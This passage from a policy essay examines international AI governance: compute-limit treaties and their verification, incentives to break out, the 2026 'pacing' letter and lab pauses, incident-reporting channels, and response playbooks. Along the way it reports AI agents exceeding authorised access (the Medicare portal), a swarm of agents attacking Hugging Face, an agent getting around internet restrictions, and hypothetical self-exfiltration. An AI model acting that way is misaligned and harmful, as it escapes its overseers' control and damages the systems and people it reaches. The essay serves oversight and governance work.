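*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a similar body that would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance. It identifies two difficulties: standards may not keep up with the technology, and countries need a reason to join. Market access gives most countries a strong reason, but it probably wouldn't persuade the United States or China, since few governments would stop trading with either over an audit report.

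Certification also assumes that the state wants its regulator to succeed. A regulator will not report a model that its own government is secretly training, and the scheme by Trager and colleagues leaves out military AI. Certification is therefore a good way to deal with careless companies in many countries, while the MIRI draft is also meant to deal with a great power that cheats.

### A treaty that waits for a danger sign

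Governments that doubt the danger might accept a conditional treaty, with limits that they negotiate now but that bind them only after an agreed warning sign. For example, the limits could take effect once any developer's AI systems completed more than 50% of its AI research with only high-level human supervision. A sceptical government would expect the limits never to take effect, so it would see little disadvantage in signing.

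The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a trigger of this kind. Any of the other parties could complain to the UN Security Council, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. No permanent member could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions came back in September.

An AI trigger would be harder to design. Companies hold the data and could stay at 49%, or count supervision more generously as they got close. The sign could also appear too late. Scher and colleagues argue against waiting because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will emerge. They also argue that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones, which takes much more invasive monitoring.

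The treaty's effectiveness also depends on which parts take effect only after the warning sign. The MIRI draft gives members 120 days to declare and consolidate their chips. If that work starts only after the sign, and AI research is by then moving ten times faster than today, developers could make more than three years' worth of progress at today's pace before the inspectors are ready. To avoid this, the chip register and inspections would have to start when the treaty is signed, and only the ban could be delayed until the sign. That would make the treaty more burdensome to join and therefore somewhat less appealing.

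### Chips, days and warning

How long a forbidden run takes depends on how many chips it uses:

time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × operations per chip per second).

Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 achieves about 990 trillion useful operations a second in training. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours.

Scher and colleagues set the limit low on purpose, so a training run can cross it without creating something dangerous. Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would need. The last column of the table assumes it is 10²⁷ FLOP with present algorithms, an invented figure that is a thousand times the limit. The other columns follow Scher and colleagues' calculations.

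| H100-equivalent chips | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | 117 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 32 years |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 2,000 years |

Suppose a government starts a forbidden run on 100,000 chips in a monitored data centre, and the resident inspectors notice the change in network traffic within an hour. By then the run has reached about a third of the 10²⁴ limit. If the government expels the inspectors and continues, other countries have nearly four months before the run reaches 10²⁷.

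A hidden site gives less warning. Say a government runs 10,000 undeclared chips, and foreign analysts take 30 days to become suspicious. The government uses its five days to explain itself, the council takes two days to approve an inspection, and the inspectors get in a day later, on day 38. The run is then 33 times over the limit but only about 3% of the way to the danger level, so the inspectors arrive well before it becomes dangerous.

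Better algorithms would shrink this margin quickly. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. After three more years at that rate, the danger level would be about 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and 10,000 chips would reach it in 43 days. The inspectors would then have five days to spare. A year later, the run would take 14 days and finish before the analysts suspected anything.

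### Algorithms that need less computation

Scher and colleagues insist on restricting research, although they dislike doing so, because algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed for a dangerous training run. After three years of ordinary progress, inspectors would have to monitor clusters 27 times smaller to keep the same protection. The cut-off would fall from 16 H100s to less than one, and eventually ordinary home computers would be enough for a dangerous run. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, nearly two years' progress at the usual rate.

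The director-general could lower the thresholds as algorithms improved, and the technical body would test models trained just under the limit to measure how fast algorithms were improving. Inspectors of medium-sized runs would allow only techniques on an approved list, because a new technique would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research.

These measures should work reasonably well against large organisations, whose staff can talk and whose training runs inspectors can see. They would be much less effective against a few people with a new idea and ordinary hardware, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. An imperfect research ban could still be useful. If it cut algorithmic progress from threefold a year to 1.5-fold, the 38-day inspection in the example would remain fast enough for about eight years instead of about three.

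If AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes ten times faster than now, a compute threshold would have to fall by two-thirds every five weeks to keep restricting the same capabilities. No treaty body could keep adjusting it that quickly, so the limit has to come into force before AI systems take over the research.

### Gains after training and from internal use

A developer can improve a finished model by training it further, giving it better tools or letting it think for longer. The MIRI draft caps further training at 10²³ FLOP per run. A developer could split one large job into many small ones to stay under the cap, so inspectors would need to add up all the computation that had gone into a model. Better prompts and longer thinking don't change the model, and the draft deals with them only by having the technical body watch for unexpected gains and adjust the limits.

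Companies' internal use of AI is a more serious gap. A company could make dangerous progress without a large training run by using its AI systems to do AI research, since this involves running models rather than training them. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing systems did not obviously seem capable enough for this to matter much. A treaty can no longer safely rely on that judgement, given how much of its own research Anthropic now reports leaving to AI systems.

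The draft's research ban would still apply whether people or machines did the research, but compliance would be hard to check. Inspectors can tell ordinary training from ordinary use fairly well, because training needs much faster connections between chips, and they can require slow cables. They would find it far harder to tell whether an AI system is designing a better training algorithm or writing accounting software, at least without reading its work. In the conference version, Scher and colleagues aim to halt progress before anyone builds a system that can automate AI research, and they accept that starting later would require more invasive controls. A treaty drafted in 2027 would probably need those controls from the beginning.

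### Hidden sites and countries outside the agreement

Large data centres are hard to hide. One with 100,000 H100s draws about 70 megawatts for the chips alone, needs large transmission lines and gives off heat that satellites can detect. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as about 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect searches to become quite difficult below 100. They estimate that authorities could register the largest clusters on the first day, clusters of 1,000 chips by about day 10 and clusters of 100 by about day 100.

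Inspectors are likely to miss small sites, but for now these sites matter least because they are slow. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would need 32 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Better algorithms would gradually remove this advantage by reducing the computation needed for a dangerous training run.

Smuggled chips are a more immediate worry. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Someone who collected between 1% and 10% of them could equip the hidden site in the worked example. Sales records and whistleblowers would help trace the chips, and members would have to offer whistleblowers protection and asylum. Even a secret government project could produce whistleblowers, because it needs technicians and some of them may be frightened of what they are building.

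Countries outside the agreement could continue without limits. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in six months, and that if the United States and China both paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They propose letting only members buy AI chips and the machines that make them. That should work for some years, because a country that lacks both would need a long time to build its own supply chain. In the conference version, they are more cautious about the whole arrangement. They list outsiders and secret state projects as two ways it might fail, and acknowledge that its chances against them are hard to predict.

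### The incentive to break out

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that an agreement to limit AI development would be unstable even if governments signed it and could verify it. A government that took superintelligence seriously enough to want a treaty would also understand that the first country to build superintelligence might gain a decisive military advantage. Each side would be tempted to abandon the limits and race ahead, and would fear that the other was about to. He contrasts this with late Cold War arms control, when both superpowers kept thousands of warheads, so neither could overturn the balance by secretly building a few hundred more.

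The argument for prevention is strongest when the takeoff is fast. Suppose two countries have equal numbers of chips. One breaks the agreement, and the other notices and follows a day later. If the takeoff lasts years, a one-day lead hardly matters, so the threat to follow is enough to deter cheating. If it lasts two days, that lead could decide the outcome, so the other members could not rely on catching up and would have to stop the run before it finished.

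Whether they could do this depends on how many chips the treaty leaves in place. On the figures used above, 100,000 chips take 117 days to reach the danger level, but a million take only 12. The draft keeps the world's chips because running existing AI models is valuable, and Scher and colleagues recognise that this makes breaking out easier. They estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if members dismantled the chips and the factories that make them. They also mention milder options, such as limits on chip production, switches that let each side disable the other's chips, and data centres in third countries. Any of these would lengthen the warning. Switches would do so at the lowest economic cost if anyone could make them secure, but a government would have to accept that a rival could turn off part of its economy.

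Scher and colleagues also reject the idea that a country could win by building superintelligence first. If nobody can control a superintelligence, that country is destroyed along with everyone else, and breaking out of a treaty makes no sense. This is probably their main disagreement with Aschenbrenner, and neither side can prove its case. A treaty's stability therefore depends on what governments believe about safety research. If one of them became convinced, rightly or wrongly, that its scientists had solved alignment, it would again see a reason to break out. A treaty meant to give safety researchers more time could thus become less stable as their work succeeded, unless its members agreed in advance on what would count as success and who could then go ahead.

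Aschenbrenner's objection is stronger against a treaty that relies on trust than against one that removes the means to cheat quickly. It is a good reason to prioritize physical limits on chips over promises about research. But it doesn't show that members would be better off without an agreement, because then every country would already be racing and nobody would get any warning.

### The state of verification research

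Much of this depends on unfinished technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* divides verification into finding the chips, confirming that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and confirming that a model's safety test results are genuine. Governments can start looking for chips with satellites and sales records. The other two tasks are harder because inspectors have to learn enough to be confident without learning the company's secrets.

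Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checks in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). One uses security features built into AI chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A cheater would have to defeat several layers at once, but engineers have not yet built or thoroughly tested many of the devices. Cryptography might one day let a company prove what its chips had computed without revealing the model, but by one rough estimate in the study, this would add 500,000 times the original computation. The proofs developed in earlier work also reveal the model's architecture, which companies often keep secret.

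Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips that can resist tampering by a capable state that fears being caught. They saw little progress in the year after that estimate, and they add one to two years for retrofitting existing chips, which brings the total to three to seven years. By the rough odds used earlier, the project has an even chance of finishing before a takeoff if it takes three years and no chance if it takes seven.

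The first version of any agreement would have to rely on inspectors stationed in data centres. That is expensive and intrusive, but governments know how to do it. The US nuclear regulator already keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. Better technology would let governments use fewer inspectors later, but there is no good reason to delay an agreement until it arrives.

Researchers and commentators have asked for faster work on verification technology. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes a programme to speed up this work so that parties who distrust each other can make agreements. The programme is low-regret because verification tools would be useful for many treaties, including ones much weaker than MIRI's.

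### The move towards pacing in 2026

In July 2026 nearly 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. According to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, OpenAI responded that the world may at some point need to pace AI progress.

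The letter doesn't call for a slowdown now. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this explains much of its support, since people could sign without agreeing that it was time to act. The letter applies the reasoning behind a conditional treaty to tools rather than law. Dawn Song of Meta argued for starting early because the necessary capabilities cannot be reliably built in a crisis, The Indian Express reports in *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms*.

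The signatories agreed on less than one might expect from their number. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. The letter is good evidence that people inside the companies are worried, but much weaker evidence that they would accept any particular limit.

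In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slower progress now, because AI was speeding up AI research and a swarm of agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He thinks even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent them on alignment.

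Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators who work inside each company with the kind of access employees have, a step Anthropic committed to without waiting for others. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training, so his plan is much milder than MIRI's. But it is harder to write into a treaty, because a limit of 10²⁴ operations is far easier to define than progress that is too fast.

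*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that the US start with limits at home. It argues that these would slow China too, because Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and can steal American algorithms. This weakens the claim that a country gains nothing by slowing down alone. An agreement would still be needed, because Chinese developers also do their own research and would have less to copy as they caught up.

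Meanwhile, the companies paused some of their own work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in August to part of the company's reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported that month that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI paused other training and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

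These pauses show that a developer can stop within days, far faster than any treaty body could order it to. But each company decided for itself what to stop and when to restart, and its rivals were free to continue. Commercial pressure also gives a company a strong reason to decide quickly that its safeguards are good enough.

An international body could add a common rule for restarting after a serious incident. If all the major developers had agreed beforehand which tests a model must pass and who would check the results, a company that paused would know that its competitors faced the same conditions. The body could also make the checks credible abroad. The Chinese government has little reason to trust American evaluators at Anthropic, and the US government would not trust Chinese evaluators at DeepSeek, but each might accept a joint team that followed the same instructions in both countries.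 Amodei's embedded evaluators could be the start of such teams. Companies can admit them in months under contracts, without a treaty, and governments could later add foreign inspectors to a working system.

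## Shared knowledge of where AI stands

Joint teams of evaluators would also produce evidence about AI that rival governments could both accept, which governments have little of now. Most of their situational awareness, or knowledge of what AI systems can do and what is currently happening, comes from their own agencies and from what companies tell them. International bodies can help governments pool this knowledge. Shared knowledge is easy to contribute before a takeoff because a government can act on what it already knows without an international vote. But knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly, and some kinds do so much faster than others.

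Four kinds matter here: scientific assessments, joint tests of AI models, notices of incidents, and an agreed vocabulary for how serious an incident is.

### Assessments and joint tests

The International AI Safety Report is AI's closest equivalent to the IPCC's climate reports. Governments asked for it at a November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and around a hundred experts contribute. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with shorter updates in between.

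The first edition covers evidence up to 5 December 2024, eight weeks before publication. During those eight weeks, OpenAI announced o3, which did far better than earlier models on difficult tests of programming and abstract reasoning, and Bengio added a separate note about it. If a yearly report takes two months to produce, its evidence is two months old at publication and 14 months old when the next report appears, or about eight months old on average. A report that closed early in 2026 would have missed the sharp rise in automated research at Anthropic over the following months.

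The UN's scientific panel also plans yearly reports and quicker briefs on particular subjects, such as the one it published ten weeks after the Hugging Face breach.

National AI institutes can be quicker because they test the models themselves. Nine countries and the EU formed a network of these institutes in November 2024, without China. In the network's first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 about four months after its release. They found that seemingly small differences in method could change the results considerably. This is worth discovering early, because if two governments run the same test with different settings and get different scores, each may suspect the other of hiding something.

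The American and British institutes also tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and published their results four weeks after it. Their governments could therefore know the results well before anyone else.

| Kind of knowledge | Who produces it | How often | Age on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Independent experts, for governments | Yearly, with shorter updates | Two months or more |
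| Joint testing | National AI institutes | Irregularly | Weeks to months after a model's release |
| Incident notice | Companies, then governments | After an incident, if at all | Days to months |
| Severity vocabulary | Researchers and standards bodies | Once, with revisions | Ages slowly |

### Why private knowledge is not enough

Two governments can both know that something is dangerous and still fail to act. Suppose each government gains 4 if both stop a risky kind of training, loses 8 if it stops alone, and gets 0 if it carries on. Each will then stop only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to stop.

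Now suppose that American and Chinese intelligence services separately find proof of the danger, but each government thinks there is only an even chance that the other has found it. Neither stops. Each government then steals a copy of the other's findings. Each now knows that the other knows about the danger, but neither knows about the other's theft. The American president still expects the Chinese government to doubt that the United States has the proof, and therefore to carry on, so he carries on too, and the Chinese government reasons the same way.

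If experts from both countries present the evidence to both governments in the same room, these doubts disappear at the same time. The danger becomes common knowledge, meaning that each government knows about it, knows that the other knows, and so on. More spying can't quite achieve this, because spies work in secret.

Common knowledge is enough here only because each government wants to stop if the other does. If each would rather continue while the other stops, both will learn about the danger from a joint briefing, but nothing else will change. Which situation governments are in depends partly on how well they know where the danger begins.

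### The threshold experiments

Two economists, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, tested this in *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012). They put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend, as ten chips worth 10 cents each and ten worth €1 each, plus €20 that they could lose but not spend. Every chip of either kind put into the common pot paid each member 5 cents. If the pot held fewer than 150 chips at the end, every member lost €15. The students could propose a group target and pledge an amount beforehand, but neither was binding.

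When the students knew that the danger point was 150 chips, most groups reached it, because each student stood to lose money by giving less. If everyone else gives 15 chips, a student who gives 14 leaves the group one chip short, saving €1 but losing just over €15.

Barrett and Dannenberg then made the size of the loss uncertain, between €10 and €20, which had little effect on cooperation. But when they told students only that the danger point lay between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely, cooperation collapsed. Most groups gave far too little to have a realistic chance of avoiding the loss.

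Within the uncertain range, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by about 1%, which is worth 15 cents to each student. An expensive chip costs the student who gives it €1. With the 5-cent payment, it returns 20 cents to that student and €2 to the group as a whole. The group would do best if everyone gave everything, but a student who then held back the ten expensive chips would save €10 and lose only about €2.

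Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, applies experiments of this kind to AI and says that cooperation collapses when either the location or the consequences of the threshold are uncertain. Barrett and Dannenberg's result is narrower, since only uncertainty about the location undermined cooperation. This matters for what a scientific panel should work on, because governments may not need to agree on exactly how bad a loss of control would be, but they do need a fairly precise idea of what would cause it.

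In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range in which the danger point could fall, and found that behaviour changed sharply once the range was narrow enough. With the payoffs from the 2012 game, contributing an expensive chip pays off for the giver only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips, or roughly 5% either side of 150. Nobody can locate the danger point for AI nearly that precisely, and better algorithms keep moving it.

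An honest panel might make it common knowledge that nobody knows where the danger begins, and the students stopped cooperating under that condition. Governments could avoid this problem by agreeing on a definite limit and a definite penalty for exceeding it. In the uncertain game, a fine of more than €8 for holding back would make full contribution the better choice for each student. A compute threshold enforced by cutting off chip sales would work the same way, even if the number were somewhat arbitrary.

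Barrett and Dannenberg varied only what they told the students, so the uncertainty almost certainly caused the collapse. The game is much less useful for predicting how states will behave. The students were equals who played once for small sums, while states deal with one another for decades and can punish or reward each other, which could make cooperation easier for them.

Other differences make cooperation on AI harder. Every student knew that a danger point existed, but some governments doubt that AI has one. No student could gain by crossing it first, whereas a government may think that reaching superintelligence first would make it dominant. The experiments also gave everyone the same information openly, so they didn't test how much private knowledge would have helped. The results support trying to reduce uncertainty about the danger point, but they don't show whether Washington and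 Beijing would cooperate if a panel succeeded.

### How long the news took in 2026

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. That delay includes both the time OpenAI took to notice and the time it then took to report what had happened. A reporting deadline can shorten only the time between noticing and reporting.

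News of the Hugging Face breach travelled much faster, partly because the victim noticed it.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | The attack begins; it lasts until 13 July | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible | 9 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish detailed reports | 46 |
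| 21 September | The UN panel publishes its brief | 72 |

Even the fastest of these steps came after the attack had ended. A three-day takeoff that began on 11 July would have ended before anyone outside the two companies heard about it. For nine days, nobody could have told a foreign government whose agents were involved, because OpenAI itself had not established this.

The delays matter more before a takeoff. The Medicare incident came 23 days before the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI had noticed it within a week and reported it within another week, other companies and governments would have had a reason to look for similar behaviour in their own systems, and nine days to do so. That might not have prevented the attack.

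Existing law might not have required such a report. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The law's definition of an incident focuses on deaths, injuries and signs of catastrophic risk, so it may not cover an agent that enters a health portal without hurting anyone. Even if a developer did report to California, that would not by itself inform the Australian government.

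### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September is meant to let their governments warn each other directly. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials had held a first AI dialogue earlier that month, during a round of trade talks. The leaders promised another exchange in or by November.

The published US-China agreement on an AI communication channel is one sentence long. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "SI", for super intelligence, where Beijing writes "AI". The White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The disagreement over the name is trivial, but the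 sentence omits nearly everything an official would need to use the channel.

Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other. The investor Stephen Wu asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would sit at each end.

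The specialists VOA interviewed gave different answers. Paul Triolo thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country, and expected technical staff to run the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and said that anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly.

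If an incident like Medicare's happened in China, it would require a warning under Triolo's trigger but probably not under Chan's. A low threshold leads to more early warnings and more false alarms. With a high one, there may be no warning until the damage is serious.

On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue should help to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported. He did not say when the channel would start or how the two sides would handle alerts, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump announced he and Xi would also establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when negotiations would start. In Shenzhen, Trump had said that the United States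 opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Beijing can't learn much about American intentions from those two statements together.

The leaders' meeting did not replace the promised exchange between officials. A Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave 27 November as the date of that exchange and said preparations were under way within the trade talks. Whether the exchange took place is unconfirmed.

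The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the Cold War hotline on 20 June 1963, in a memorandum whose annex specified the cable route, the equipment and the languages. It was working on 30 August, ten weeks later. Ten weeks after the September summit would be early December 2026, but Trump and Xi published no such annex.

Being part of the trade talks gives the AI channel senior sponsors, since Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, lead the talks. It also exposes the channel to every dispute over tariffs and chips. China has refused contact in a crisis before, as when its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. An AI channel run by technical staff, who test it every week regardless of the state of trade relations, would be harder to suspend as a political gesture.

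Even a working channel doesn't let either government verify what the other says. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, pointed out that neither government has a clear way to assure the other that an AI intrusion is not a deliberate attack. An assurance is more believable if the recipient can check it, so the two governments could agree that whoever sends a warning also sends the technical details needed to find and remove the agents. A government that intended the attack would be reluctant to share those details.

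### What wider bodies could add

When a reporter asked whether China's dialogue with Washington would be enough for global AI governance, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson replied that China wanted the UN to remain the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). That answer serves China's diplomatic interests, since China has more support in the UN than in most smaller groups. But the reporter's question was a good one, because a dialogue between two countries leaves all the others uninformed.

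When an American company's agent reached Australia's health system, for example, no warning between Washington and Beijing would have helped. 聯合新聞網's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制* reports that China and Australia agreed in November to start their own dialogue on AI safety, governance and applications. Connecting every pair of 30 countries this way would take 435 channels, however, compared with only 30 if each country reported to a common office.

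The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents shows what such an office can do. The Soviet government did not publicly announce the Chernobyl accident for nearly three days, and did so only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. The convention now obliges a state to notify "forthwith" any country that a release may physically affect, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It sets out the information to send, including the time, place and nature of the accident and how it is likely to develop, and requires every member to name a contact point, so states don't have to negotiate these arrangements during an emergency.

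The convention also has gaps that AI negotiators should expect in an AI agreement. It sets no deadline in hours, and the country where the accident happened judges whether the release is serious enough to report. Countries do not have to report accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five recognised nuclear powers said they would do so voluntarily. Governments would probably demand a similar exemption for military AI, where a misunderstanding could be most dangerous.

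Radiation is also easier for foreigners to detect than an AI agent. The Swedes needed only their own instruments, while a government that finds an AI agent in its networks may see what looks like ordinary hacking. An AI convention would therefore depend much more on companies reporting to their own governments. But it could also reach more countries at once, because an agent on the internet might affect almost any of them.

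Health law is a better model for uncertain events. Mengesha notes that the International Health Regulations create common knowledge by requiring governments to report within fixed deadlines. Governments have 48 hours to assess an event and another 24 to notify the World Health Organization (WHO). An official considers four questions, such as whether the event is unusual and whether it could spread abroad, and must report if the answer to at least two is yes. The WHO can also ask a government about rumours and expect a first reply within 24 hours.

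An AI version could ask whether a system exceeded its authorised limits, whether it might still be running, whether it reached another country, and whether another government might mistake its actions for an attack. Two yes answers would trigger a notice. The Medicare incident would qualify because the agent exceeded its authorised limits and reached another country, though it did little known damage. The power to ask questions would also have been useful after the Hugging Face attack, because a formal request to every major developer on 16 July might have led OpenAI to check its own agents sooner.

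Even so, 72 hours is as long as the whole takeoff in the earlier worked example. Such a treaty would be valuable mainly because governments would see a series of smaller incidents first and would already know whom to call. Response plans would cover what they should do after the call.

### Agreeing on how bad it is

Officials who receive a notice need to know how worried to be. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found that existing definitions of loss of control varied so much that policymakers had no workable common meaning. Some covered failures that were already happening, and others covered only superintelligence. The researchers reviewed 130 works, extracted 12 concrete scenarios and compared them by severity, meaning how many people the event harms and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how difficult it is to stop the harm once it has begun. They arrived at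 three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, but not enough to count as a national-level event under the economic threshold that US agencies use.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though not impossible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction.

These categories would help legislators avoid writing the same rule for a misbehaving chatbot and for human extinction. They would be less useful to an official responding to an incident in progress. The Medicare and Hugging Face incidents would probably both count as deviations, the lowest degree, yet the Hugging Face incident helped persuade many people in the industry that progress was too fast. Persistence is also hard to judge during an incident, because nobody yet knows whether attempts to stop it will work.

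The IAEA's scale for nuclear events, which runs from 1 to 7, deals with part of this problem. Regulators can rate an event on the failure of safety systems as well as on the harm, so a plant that loses most of its protection without releasing any radiation can still get a serious rating. AI needs a similar scale for near misses. It could measure how close an incident came to what Apollo Research calls a "state of vulnerability", as well as how much damage the incident did. In that state, an AI system has, or could get, enough capability and access for a single malfunction to cause a bounded or strict loss of control.

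Even with an agreed scale, people can rate an event slowly or wrongly. Japan rated the Fukushima accident at 4 on 12 March 2011, 5 on 18 March and 7, the maximum, on 12 April. Mengesha points out that AI events will be even harder to classify. If a model copied itself out of its developer's control but then failed to improve itself, for example, it would be unclear how dangerous the situation was. An official should therefore be able to send a notice first and settle the rating later.

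### Secrecy, stale reports and racing

Companies and governments have good reasons to keep quiet. A company may fear lawsuits or losing customers, and a warning about how an agent got into a system could help other attackers do the same. VOA quotes Triolo as saying that whether the US-China channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Much of the problem goes away if companies and governments first report only that something has happened, which systems are at risk and how serious it looks. Engineers can then share how the agent got in with whoever has to repair the damage. Secrecy is a stronger objection to publishing what the newest models can do, because a government can't easily describe an advantage without giving some of it away.

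An international report will always lag behind current AI, and the lag matters more as progress accelerates. If AI research moves ten times faster than now, eight-month-old evidence will be as outdated as evidence from almost seven years ago is today. A slow institution can't fix this by writing faster, but it can shift effort from ranking models to work that stays useful longer, such as test methods, definitions, contact points and explanations of how control fails. Current measurements are better left to the institutes and companies that can produce them in days.

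The most worrying objection is that shared knowledge could speed up the race. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled competing AI teams in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) and found that danger increased as the teams learned more about one another's capabilities. A team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners on safety. Knowing who is ahead could also prevent the agreement MacAskill and Moorhouse hope for, in which countries promise to share the benefits while none of them knows who will win.

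Ignorance can also start a race. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the US expanded its own forces partly in response. In 1961, satellite photographs showed that the Soviets had very few. Better information would have weakened the case for some of that expansion.

Which effect is stronger probably depends on the information. News that a rival is six months behind encourages racing, while news that nobody can reliably control the systems both sides are building gives them a shared reason to slow down. Some findings do both. Evidence that AI can automate research is a warning, but it also makes racing more attractive. Companies already publish such evidence, though. Anthropic has announced how much of its research AI now does, and any government that wanted to race could read it. An international panel would add little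 to the incentive to race by confirming the number, and could do more good by getting American and Chinese experts to agree publicly on what could go wrong.

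## Response plans agreed in advance

A response playbook sets out which events trigger which actions, who acts and in what order, so that most decisions are made before an official learns, for example, that an AI system has escaped its developer's control. An international body can spend a year or more preparing the playbook. When one of those events occurs, the named officials and companies carry out steps that their governments have already approved.

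Governments had little of this in place in 2025. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Companies' safety frameworks also differed in how they escalated problems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an exercise in Washington that April in which participants played American agencies and the Chinese government as they received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of it, and that writing one to cover every threat seemed impossible. But a plan can be useful without covering every threat, because many emergencies need the same contacts, legal powers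 and rules about who decides.

### What a usable playbook contains

An official has to be able to check quickly whether the trigger has been met. If the trigger were "a serious loss of control", people would argue about whether one had happened. "An AI system is running on computers that its developer has not authorised, and the developer cannot stop it within an hour" is much closer to a yes-or-no question.

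Even a good trigger may produce mostly false alarms, because real emergencies are rare. If a monitoring system raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and a real emergency happens once in ten years, officials will get three or four false alarms for every real one. If the playbook requires two independent reports before anyone acts, both will be false on the same day only about once in 2,700 years. But two reports are rarely independent, since both may rely on the same developer's logs, and waiting for the second takes time.

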